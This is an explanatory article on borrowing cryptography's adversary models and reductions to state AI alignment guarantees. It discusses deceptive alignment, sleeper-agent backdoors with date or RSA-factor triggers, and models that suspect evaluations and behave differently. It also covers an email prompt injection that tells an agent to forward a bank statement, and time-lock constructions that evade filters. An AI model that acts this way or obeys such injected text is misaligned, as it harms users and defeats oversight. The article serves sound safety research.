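# Stating AI alignment guarantees through adversary models and reductions

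## What a cryptographic guarantee consists of

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the question as whether advanced systems "reliably follow intended goals". Developers mostly try to answer it by testing a model in many situations and counting the bad outcomes.

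Some researchers, many of them from theoretical computer science, want claims that also cover behaviour no test has revealed, and they follow the example of modern cryptography. A cryptographer who calls a cipher secure must supply four things: an exact definition of what counts as breaking it (the winning condition), a statement of what the attacker can see and do, an assumption that some computational task is hard, and a proof, called a reduction, that any successful attack would refute the assumption.

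### One cipher in four parts

Messages are strings of bits. The XOR operation, written ⊕, compares two strings position by position and gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, so XORing with the same string twice restores the original. In the one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key k of the same length as the message m, and the sender transmits k ⊕ m. For example, the message 010 under the key 110 becomes 100. An eavesdropper who sees 100 learns nothing about the message, because each of the eight possible three-bit messages becomes 100 under exactly one of the eight equally likely keys. Rosulek (2021), in *One-Time Pad & Kerckhoffs' Principle*, proves this for every length. The result holds no matter how much computing power the eavesdropper has, but the key must be as long as the message and can be used for only one message.

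A version with a shorter key uses a public, deterministic program G to stretch the key k into a longer string, and the sender transmits G(k) ⊕ m. The one-time pad's proof no longer applies, because G's output cannot be truly random. If G stretches 128 bits to 256, for example, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. It may still be true that no feasible attacker can distinguish G(k) from a random string, and that claim needs all four parts.

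The winning condition is defined by a game. The attacker, a program A, picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The game draws a fresh key, chooses one of the messages with a fair coin toss, encrypts it, and gives A the ciphertext. A wins if it correctly identifies which message was encrypted. Random guessing wins half the time, so only success above 1/2 counts. Cryptographers chose this goal because it is easier than recovering the key. An attacker who could recover the key could also win the game, so a proof that no attacker can beat random guessing also rules out key recovery.

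The attacker A knows G and the whole cipher, chooses both messages and sees one ciphertext per key, but never sees the key. It may follow any strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. It therefore cannot try all 2^n keys. (Rosulek calculates that at 2018 cloud prices 2^92 processor cycles would cost about $20 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States, and a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values.) A could still guess the key by luck, so the definition allows a *negligible* advantage, one that, like 1/2^n but unlike 1/n^5, shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n.

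We assume that G is a pseudorandom generator, meaning that no polynomial-time program can tell G's output on a random key from a truly random string of the same length. A program that tries to tell them apart is called a distinguisher, D. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on strings from G and how often it does so on random strings. G is pseudorandom if this advantage is negligible for every polynomial-time D.

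That leaves the reduction, which Ciampi (2023), in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, sets out in full. Suppose some efficient A wins the game with probability 0.6. Then anyone can build a distinguisher from it:

1. D receives a string y, which is either random or an output of G.
2. D runs A and collects its two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. D tosses a coin b and gives A the string y ⊕ m_b as the ciphertext.
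4. D outputs 1 if A names b correctly, and 0 if it does not.

When y is random, A is attacking a one-time pad and succeeds with probability exactly 0.5. When y comes from G, A is attacking the real cipher and succeeds with probability 0.6. D outputs 1 with these same probabilities, so its advantage is 0.1. D does little work beyond running A, so if A is efficient then D is too. An advantage that stays at 0.1 as keys get longer is not negligible, so D contradicts the assumption about G, and no such A can exist. More generally, if no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above ε, no efficient attacker wins with probability above 1/2 + ε.

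This argument does not depend on how A works, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is the feature alignment researchers would most like to copy.

The guarantee is worst-case over attackers and messages, meaning that the bound holds for every efficient attacker and every pair of messages. It is average-case over keys, meaning that the probabilities are averaged over the distribution from which the key is drawn. Averaging over keys is safe because the defenders draw the key themselves, by a procedure they know. The bound has to hold for every efficient attacker and every pair of messages because the attacker controls both the strategy and the messages.

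### What the proof leaves open

Ciampi lists two ways the cipher can still fail: someone finds a weakness in G, or the definition of security was too weak for how people use the cipher.

Rosulek's example of a bad generator illustrates the first. The generator G outputs its key twice, so a distinguisher only has to check whether the two halves match. They always match for G, but for a random string they match with probability 1/2^n. A cipher that uses G is insecure too. An attacker can submit one message of all zeros and another whose halves differ, and can always tell which was encrypted by checking whether the halves of the ciphertext match.

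The second kind of failure can happen even if G has no flaw. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the stretched key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only one ciphertext per key.

No one has proved that a pseudorandom generator exists, either. The only evidence for the candidates in use is that they have survived years of public attack. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A larger class, PSPACE, contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it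 takes. The lecture notes *PRGs and security* (2023) explain how pseudorandom generators relate to P and NP. "Is this string an output of G?" is an NP question, since the key is the certificate. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could answer it, and that algorithm would be a distinguisher. Cryptographic guarantees are therefore conditional, but they are valuable because they limit the doubt to a few plainly stated assumptions that many people have tried to break.

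### Checking a stronger party

A cipher keeps information from an opponent, but alignment researchers more often want to get reliable information out of a system that knows more than they do and may be misleading them. The closest tool in theoretical computer science is the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power and a supply of random bits exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The procedure has *completeness* if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, and *soundness* if the verifier rejects a false claim whatever a dishonest prover does. Both usually hold with high probability rather than certainty.

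In the standard illustration of an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The verifier puts both balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If they do not, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. The verifier can therefore be justifiably confident of a difference they cannot see. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe extends well beyond what a short written certificate could establish.

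This setup resembles *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. If the verifier is a person and the prover is a model, soundness is the property we would want, because it means a false answer fails even if the model does its best to get it accepted. Several proposals have this structure, including debate, in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. To prove anything about such a procedure, theorists usually model the person as a *human judgment oracle*, which reliably answers any small question in one step. This assumption is much less well tested than the assumptions about generators.

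### Why clean tests are not enough

Soundness against a dishonest party matters because of *deceptive alignment*, a scenario in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims that would show later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gave the original account. If a model has an objective that extends beyond the current training step, further training could change that objective, so the model has a reason to act as its trainers want until the threat is over. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines deceptive alignment more briefly as high-reward behaviour adopted mainly for instrumental reasons.

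The 2019 account was hypothetical. The later paper cites a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave well under one date and badly under another, and found that in the largest models the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This is evidence that such a pattern can persist once it exists, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one.

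Testing has a limit even where there is no deception. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is about 0.05 when p = 3/n. So after n clean tests, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

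A thousand clean tests are therefore still consistent with three failures in every thousand uses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated language models on templated school mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million, and where no failure occurred, the upper bound on the failure rate was still 5.3 in a million. This bound is stricter than 3/n, since a system with that failure rate would produce a clean million about one time in 200. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of three in a million means 3,000 failures daily. That may be tolerable for a chatbot's arithmetic errors, but to exclude a one-in-a-billion catastrophe at the confidence of the 3/n bound, a developer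 would need three billion clean tests.

Better statistics can help developers learn more from the same tests. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sample responses to each test query to estimate how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it usually does not, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next session will contain a *type* of failure that testers have not yet seen. Their bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops testing as soon as it looks good.

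Both methods depend on a sampling assumption. Jones and colleagues draw test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Li, Hays and colleagues draw test inputs independently from a fixed deployment distribution, and their extension to other test distributions covers known shifts. Both methods give good average-case guarantees, provided the tests are a fair sample of use.

That proviso doesn't hold for a model that recognises tests. For example, a model might misbehave only when the date in its input is after its release. It would pass every test with an earlier date, however many were run, so 3/n bounds its failure rate only under test conditions.

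Current models have at least some ability to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort transcripts into these two groups. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A model that can do this when asked might never do it unprompted, but some have raised the question themselves. Apollo Research (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that speculated during evaluations about whether they were being evaluated.

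It is less clear whether this changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs from chat to simulated robot control, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. These are correlations, and in one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

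Cryptographers assume an attacker whether or not one is present. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris gives two separate reasons for doing the same with AI. The first is generality, since a method that works against an eavesdropper works on every connection, even though few connections have one. The second is that the opponent may be real, since a misaligned model would look for the harmful actions that its reviewers miss. Shlegeris adds that the training process itself is not such an opponent, so the relevant question about training is how common bad models are among those it might produce. How far this justifies research aimed at the worst case is disputed.

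The four parts can, in theory, be carried over to AI. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game that the attacker wins when the system's output violates a predicate φ, a yes-or-no standard of acceptable behaviour. The attacker's advantage is how far its success rate exceeds the failure rate that the definition already allows without an attacker. (The paper calls good behaviour without an attacker "completeness", which differs from completeness in an interactive proof.) However, no program can compute φ, so deciding who won is often the hard part in alignment, whereas anyone can check whether A named the right message in the cipher game. Most of the proposed counterparts in the table are ways of coping with this difficulty.

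| Part of the guarantee | In the XOR cipher | Proposed counterpart in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Winning condition | A tells two messages apart more often than half the time | The system's output violates a stated standard, or an overseer accepts a false answer |
| Adversary's powers | Polynomial time; knows G, picks the messages, sees one ciphertext | A user or the model itself, with stated access to inputs, training data or weights, and a stated limit on computation |
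| Assumption | No efficient program tells G's output from random strings | People answer small questions reliably; some computational task is hard; training has found the behaviour it rewards |
| Reduction | Success of 0.6 against the cipher gives an advantage of 0.1 against G | Any strategy that gets a harmful or false output past the overseer yields a violation of the assumption |

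## Writing AI safety as a security game

Villa and colleagues offer the most literal version of the cipher game for AI. They treat any AI system, from an image classifier to an agent that runs code, as two algorithms. LEARN turns training data into a model, in rounds that stand for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. INFER takes the model, the user's prompt and a context, and returns a result. The context is whatever else the application supplies, such as the developer's instructions or a tool's output. The predicate φ accepts a result only if it is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context.

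A preliminary game measures how well the system performs when nobody interferes with it. An efficient algorithm B, which can read the world's data but not the trained model, picks a prompt and a context. The system is *p-complete* if, for every such B, φ accepts the result with probability at least p.

The security game then adds an attacker, whose powers depend on a set of flags:

1. The game collects training data for each round and runs LEARN. Under the flag *inject_learn*, the attacker may first replace the data. Under *see_model*, the attacker can read the resulting model.
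2. Under *black_box*, the attacker may send the finished model as many queries as its running time allows.
3. The attacker picks a prompt. Under *inject_infer* it picks the context too; otherwise the context is empty.
4. INFER returns a result. The attacker wins if φ rejects it, unless a second predicate, ψ, marks the win as trivial.

The purpose of ψ is to exclude wins that show nothing about the system's security, such as when an attacker fills the training data with the claim that elephants can fly and then asks whether elephants can fly. Villa and colleagues do count it as a real attack if someone plants bomb instructions in online copies of a recipe and later asks the model for the recipe. They say that ψ should depend on how the attacker changed the data and on the final exchange, but they give no general rule, so someone has to decide where the line between these two cases lies.

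The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is ε-secure, for a given set of flags and a given ψ, if no polynomial-time attacker has an advantage above ε.

The baseline here, 1 − p, depends on the system, whereas the cipher game's baseline of 1/2 comes from a coin toss. A small advantage therefore does not imply a small failure rate. For example, a system that fails 40% of the time with or without an attacker is perfectly secure by this definition. B can be any efficient algorithm, including one that always outputs a well-known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training), so p already reflects attacks that need no access to the model. The advantage measures only what an attacker gains by reading the model, querying it or corrupting its data.

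### One round with an email agent

In an example from Villa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the unread emails in an inbox. The model first returns a short program that fetches the emails, calls the model again to summarise them, and sends the user the summary. φ accepts this program because it does what the user asked.

The second call is the weak point, because its prompt contains text that strangers wrote. Suppose the flags are *black_box* and *inject_infer*. The attacker queries the model until it finds a promising wording, then submits a prompt containing an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. If INFER returns a summary that mentions this odd request, φ accepts it and the attacker loses. If INFER returns a command to forward the statement, φ rejects it. The attacker never touched the training data, so ψ does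 not apply and the attacker wins. (A real sender controls only the email, not the whole prompt, but a proof against the stronger attacker covers the weaker one.)

Experiments can give a lower bound on the advantage. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injected instructions of this kind, reports that the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against its model and 94.0% against an earlier defended model, Meta-SecAlign. If both models failed 2% of the time at baseline (an invented figure), the advantages would be at least 0.113 and 0.92. They could be higher because the definition covers every efficient attacker and the experiment included only three.

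### Private training data against a useful model

The first of the paper's two main results is that keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness. It relies on a game from *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022). The attacker chooses n − 1 training records and two candidates for the nth. A coin toss decides which candidate becomes the nth record, LEARN trains a model on all n, and the attacker inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used. Let ε be the largest amount by which any efficient attacker's success rate exceeds 1/2.

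Now take a classifier that should label cats *a* and dogs *b*. Start with n correctly labelled training pictures and swap the labels one at a time until all of them are wrong. Each swap changes one record, so it can shift the probability that the classifier gives a new picture its original label by at most 2ε, and all n swaps can shift it by at most 2nε. Before the swaps, this probability is the classifier's accuracy, p. After them, every cat is labelled *b* and every dog *a*, and a learner that is equally good with either naming gives the original label with probability at most 1 − p. So p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε, which gives p ≤ 1/2 + nε. If ε is negligible, as cryptographers usually require, the classifier is barely better than guessing at random.

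The proof assumes that the learner has no prior idea what *a* and *b* mean, that every record is confidential, and that ε is negligible. If ε is not negligible, the conflict is much milder. With a thousand pictures and an ε of 0.0005, the bound on accuracy is 1, which is no constraint. But that ε gives little protection, since a program that publishes one randomly chosen record half the time would satisfy it. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) makes the same argument, changing one record at a time, and concludes that the problem is measuring privacy by a difference in probabilities. Differential privacy uses a ratio instead. Changing one record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^t, where t is small but not negligible, for example 0.1.

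Developers can train language models this way, but the models are less capable. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Google model with t at most 2. By a bound that Salem and colleagues report, an attacker guessing whether a particular passage was in the training data or blanked out could still be right up to 88% of the time. In practice, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorised text when they tested about a million training samples. The model was roughly as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size.

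### Proving two objectives separately

The second result concerns a φ that combines two standards, such as φ₁ for harmlessness and φ₂ for helpfulness. A "creative" model proposes an answer meant to satisfy φ₂. A "boring" model reads the prompt and the proposed answer, then accepts or rejects the answer according to φ₁. The system releases accepted answers and otherwise returns an empty one. The theorem is that if each model is complete and secure for its own task, the combined system is complete and secure for φ.

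The proof is a reduction. Given an attacker A on the combined system, we can build an attacker on the creative model alone that runs A and simulates the boring model for it. We can build an attacker on the boring model in the same way. A cannot tell the simulation from the real system, and whenever A wins, one of the two new attackers should win too, so A's probability of winning is at most the sum of theirs. For example, if each model fails 1% of the time at baseline and an attacker can add at most one percentage point to each rate, the combined system fails at most 4% of the time under attack.

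The proof sketch omits a case. Suppose a user asks for bomb instructions, the creative model supplies them, and the boring model rightly rejects them. Neither model has failed at its task, but the system returns an empty answer, which may not count as helpful. The bound holds only if φ accepts an empty answer whenever the boring model is right to reject.

A larger problem is that the reduction assumes two AI models are each secure, which is the kind of claim we wanted to prove. The cipher's proof, by contrast, rests on an assumption about a generator that anyone can study and attack. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says more generally that for AI agents "it is unclear what the security assumption could be".

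### Where the game stalls for alignment

Both theorems take φ as given. Villa and colleagues define it relative to the developer's goals, so if a developer wants a model to say that elephants can fly, that answer is acceptable. The game can establish that a system meets a standard, but choosing that standard is a large part of alignment.

Some researchers choose settings where the standard is easy to state. *AgentSecBench* (2026) hides a request for a random marker string in a document and counts a violation if the marker appears in the output, which a program can check. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers only zero-sum games between an attacker and a defender, where helping one side hurts the other. Neither approach extends easily to the open-ended tasks people give AI systems.

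The other difficulty is that the theory doesn't count the model as an attacker. Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". If a model has bad aims of its own, the resulting failures count toward 1 − p, which the advantage formula subtracts, and the theory has no method for showing that p is high. The modular construction also relies on cooperation that a deceptive model might not give. According to Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), which presents the same work, the creative model must write code with enough structure and documentation for the boring model to verify it.

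Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes some progress on both problems. Dongol studies agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted, and replaces φ with a comparison to a reference agent, which follows the same plan but never obeys instructions found in what it reads. An agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. For example, if an assistant's plan is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction that obtains the calendar doesn't violate security, because the reference agent would also send it, but an injected instruction that obtains a password reset code does.

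In this game the attacker also decides which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is secure against all such choices if, before reading any untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injected instruction could call. The email agent could still show the user a summary but could no longer forward a bank statement.

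The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. It therefore excludes a model whose obedience depends on the user's secrets, as it might if the model had its own aims. The theorem also covers only leaks and only agents with a fixed plan. A monitor that blocked every tool call would meet the security definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent is still useful.

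### What "worst case" can range over

The meaning of a worst-case guarantee depends on what the adversary gets to choose.

| The adversary chooses | What a proof would establish | What it would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No feasible search finds an input that makes this model misbehave | An honest training process and a standard of harm |
| Training data | The model stays acceptable even if someone tampers with its data | The training algorithm and a rule about trivial wins |
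| The learned algorithm | A safeguard works on any model that training might produce | The safeguard itself and a standard of harm |
| The harm function | A safeguard works whatever outcomes turn out to be harmful | Some limit on the model or its outputs |
| An opponent's messages in an oversight protocol | The overseer accepts no false answer, whatever the opponent argues | The overseer's judgment on small questions |

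A guarantee against a stronger adversary also holds against a weaker one, but the reverse is not always true. Salem and colleagues prove this for privacy. In the ordinary membership game, the training records are a random sample, and the attacker guesses whether a given record was among them. An attacker who can win that game can also win the stricter game from the cat-and-dog proof, where the attacker chooses the records, so a system that is secure in the stricter game is also secure in the ordinary one. However, a system can be secure in the ordinary game and fail the stricter one.

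If the adversary chooses only prompts, developers can work on the model they have, for instance by adversarial training, which trains it on the worst inputs found so far. Defence is much harder when the adversary chooses the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that screens prompts for a model it can query but not inspect. The paper constructs a model that follows instructions hidden in time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The model has time to solve a puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot tell that the prompt contains one. If the model shares a secret key with the malicious user, no polynomial-time filter works.

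These theorems show that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. They matter more if, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued, we should plan for the worst algorithm training might find. The adversary has a similar power in backdoor-detection games, where it picks the hidden trigger.

Ball and colleagues also let the harm function vary. For any model, they construct a second model and a harm function. The second model's outputs are harmful under that function, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Villa and colleagues object that this harm function depends on a secret message hidden in the outputs, which the filter cannot read, and that this contradicts their completeness condition. They are right that this construction does not make bomb instructions hard to spot, and Ball and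 colleagues agree that filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. But the modular theorem assumes that the filter is complete, and that assumption may be false when harm is hard to recognise, as in scalable oversight.

In an oversight protocol, the adversary can be the model itself, which controls only its messages to the overseer. Red-teaming also treats the model as the adversary, but it tests a limited number of strategies, whereas a soundness proof must cover every strategy the protocol permits.

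## Training a model against its worst inputs

If the adversary chooses only prompts, developers can respond by changing what they train for. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small:

min_θ E_{x∼D} [L(θ, x)]

Here L(θ, x) measures how badly the model does on the input x, and D is the distribution of training inputs. Worst-case training replaces the average with a maximum over a set S of permitted inputs:

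min_θ max_{x∈S} L(θ, x)

The two objectives can favour different models. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely inputs. Model A has a loss of 0.01 on each, while model B has a loss of 0 on 999 of them and 1 on the last. B has a lower average loss than A (0.001 against 0.01) but a higher maximum (1 against 0.01). If L is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the maximum is 0 only when no permitted input causes a catastrophe.

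A model that does nothing could also score 0, so developers need both objectives. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, looks for a model that earns a high average reward and always behaves *acceptably*. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, but deceiving an overseer might not. Hubinger uses Paul Christiano's two conditions for a useful standard of acceptability: developers could be happy with any high-reward model that always met it, and meeting it would not make a hard task much harder.

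The choice of S matters too. If an attacker can show a classifier anything, they could repaint a stop sign as a yield sign, and then no classifier would do better than chance, according to lecture notes from MIT. Most research on images therefore permits only small changes to the pixels. The notes also describe a 2020 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues that permits any input but lets the classifier decline to answer. With language models, S can include any text if a person judges each response on its own merits.

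### Why the search cannot give a guarantee

Nobody can compute the maximum over all texts, so developers approximate it with a loop called adversarial training:

1. Developers train the model on ordinary examples.
2. An attacker, which may be a person, a program or another model, searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably.
3. An overseer checks what the attacker found, and the confirmed failures join the training data.
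4. Developers retrain the model, and the attacker starts again.

If the attacker always found the worst input in S, this loop would train on the min-max objective. A real attacker finds some input x′, whose loss L(θ, x′) is only a lower bound on the maximum. Training can push that lower bound to zero while the maximum stays at 1. Christiano gave an example in 2018 in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would find about two dozen failures, and each further failure would take about as long as all the earlier ones together.

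In 2019 Christiano described a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody had factored the number when Hubinger discussed the example. The model can recognise the factors with a single multiplication, but an attacker who wanted to trigger the bad behaviour in training would have to find them, and even a perfect understanding of the model wouldn't help with that. If someone publishes the factors years later, the deployed model may read them and misbehave.

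We can write this as a reduction. Suppose an efficient attacker could find the trigger in every model of this kind. We could then factor a new number by building a model whose trigger is that number's factors, running the attacker, and reading the factors off the input it returned. So if factoring is hard, no such attacker exists. The hardness assumption here makes the bad behaviour hard to find, whereas in the XOR cipher it protected the user.

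The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. One of Hubinger's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 an attacker could not be sure that such a proof existed, whereas RSA-2048 certainly has factors.

These examples, like the time-lock construction of Ball and colleagues, show only that such models can exist. But a deceptive model would have a reason to look for conditions its trainers cannot fake.

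### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano's proposed repair, *relaxed adversarial training*, makes the attacker's job easier by letting it describe a set of inputs, such as "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a specific bad input. An overseer estimates how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model accordingly.

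Hubinger turns this into a formula. Let α be the event that an input in deployment fits the description, and C the event that the model behaves unacceptably. The penalty is

P(α) × P(C | α),

with both probabilities estimated by the overseer. For example, the overseer might expect one deployment input in a million to contain the factors, and expect the model to misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is then 0.9 in a million, which at a billion queries a day would mean 900 bad responses daily. If the estimates are right, the penalty is never more than the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that total when the description covers every failure.

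The factor P(α) also deals with unfair descriptions, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Christiano had to forbid these because no model could do well on them. Hubinger's formula lets the attacker submit them, but if the model is good, the overseer should judge that such inputs will almost never occur.

The overseer has a difficult job. It cannot run the model on an input that nobody can construct, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Hubinger's overseer is an *amplified* version of the model, for instance a person who can consult many copies of it and has tools for inspecting it. For the scheme to work, four conditions must hold:

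- Whenever the overseer puts the probability of unacceptable behaviour below some small ε, the true probability is below ε.
- For any model whose true probability is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
- The attacker can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, also without too much difficulty, a good model that the overseer can confidently clear.

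In the language of interactive proofs, the first three conditions provide soundness, and the last, which Hubinger considers the most critical, provides completeness. An overseer can be suspicious by default, so a bad model fails unless it can win the overseer's confidence. But a good model has to win that confidence too, so it must be transparent enough for the overseer to rule out rare failures. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without such transparency.

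If the overseer is built from the model, a misaligned model might produce a misaligned overseer. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version to check newer ones. If oversight would start to fail after r training steps, the check has to happen before then. When the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, developers go back to the point just before it appeared and retrain from there. This requires a trustworthy model to start from and a safe estimate of r.

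Christiano also warned that if developers keep training away the failures their inspection tools reveal, they may be left with only the failures that people can't understand.

The repair replaces one hard problem, constructing the bad input, with another, understanding the model well enough to predict it. It does not reduce the guarantee to an assumption that others have tested independently. If the first condition holds, the guarantee follows almost by definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a mathematical version of the overseer's task, estimating rare failures from a network's weights.

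### Human attackers and fictional injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tried the ordinary loop, with concrete inputs and human attackers. They were interested in high-stakes settings, where a single failure could be catastrophic, and used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, which a classifier had to block if it introduced an injury to any character.

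The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages. Contractors then wrote 1,492 new passages to fool it, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more, and contractors made another 4,904 with an editing tool that suggested changes. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the new passages added to the training data.

Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The last classifier was therefore more robust against these attackers, who would find about half as many failures in the same number of hours.

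Adversarial training did not improve the worst case, though. The contractors still found failures, so if each failure has a loss of 1, the maximum loss was 1 both before and after training. Doubling the search time is also a small gain by the standards of cryptography, where adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key. Even an enormous search time would not prove a model safe, because an attacker could search for centuries without triggering the RSA model.

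Search time doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues tested this separately on 100,033 passages that they had not selected for difficulty, of which 2,447 were injurious. The first and last classifiers each missed two of the injurious passages. By the same statistics as the 3/n rule, two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%. The low miss rate came mainly from a strict threshold. The team blocked any passage that the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. Raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, but a threshold this strict might reduce quality more on other tasks.

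The team later became less optimistic about its results. One member spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and found a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass. The team also suspected that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make the contractors take longer to find failures without making the classifiers safer on other inputs.

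The experiment may have been too pessimistic because its classifier was small, at 304 million parameters, and could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence. The team argued that the catastrophes it worries about most, such as a model hacking the data centre it runs in, require a lot of skill, and that a model with this skill should easily be able to avoid using it that way. Testing this argument would require a task that only a competent model can fail.

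### Training the attacker as well

Contractors are slow, and Ziegler's team retrained its classifier only occasionally. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the attacker and trains it at the same time as the defender. The method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025. Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites the request in two ways without changing its meaning, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model compares the results, and the attacker and defender both learn from its preferences.

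The attacker gets a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. It gets none for provoking gibberish, as it would if its reward were the opposite of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues argue that such a reward would make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender less robust.

The defender, π, learns to maximise

E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

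where x is the attacker's prompt, y is the defender's answer, R is the reward, and π₀ is the defender's original model. The second term keeps π close to π₀, more strongly when β is larger. The attacker has a similar objective, which keeps its prompts close to readable text. Both objectives are averages over the prompts that this attacker produces, so the defender isn't training on the maximum over S.

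Paulus and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium, a pair of models that are each the best response to the other. The proof assumes that each model can set its response to every prompt independently, as in a table, and it does not show that training a real network reaches the equilibrium. The equilibrium defender could still give any answer that the original model could, including unsafe ones, because its probability for each answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(R/β). At the β of 0.1 used in the experiments, lowering an answer's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the alternatives.

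Paulus and colleagues trained two open-weight models and attacked each one before and after training. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama 3.1-8B, before | Llama 3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
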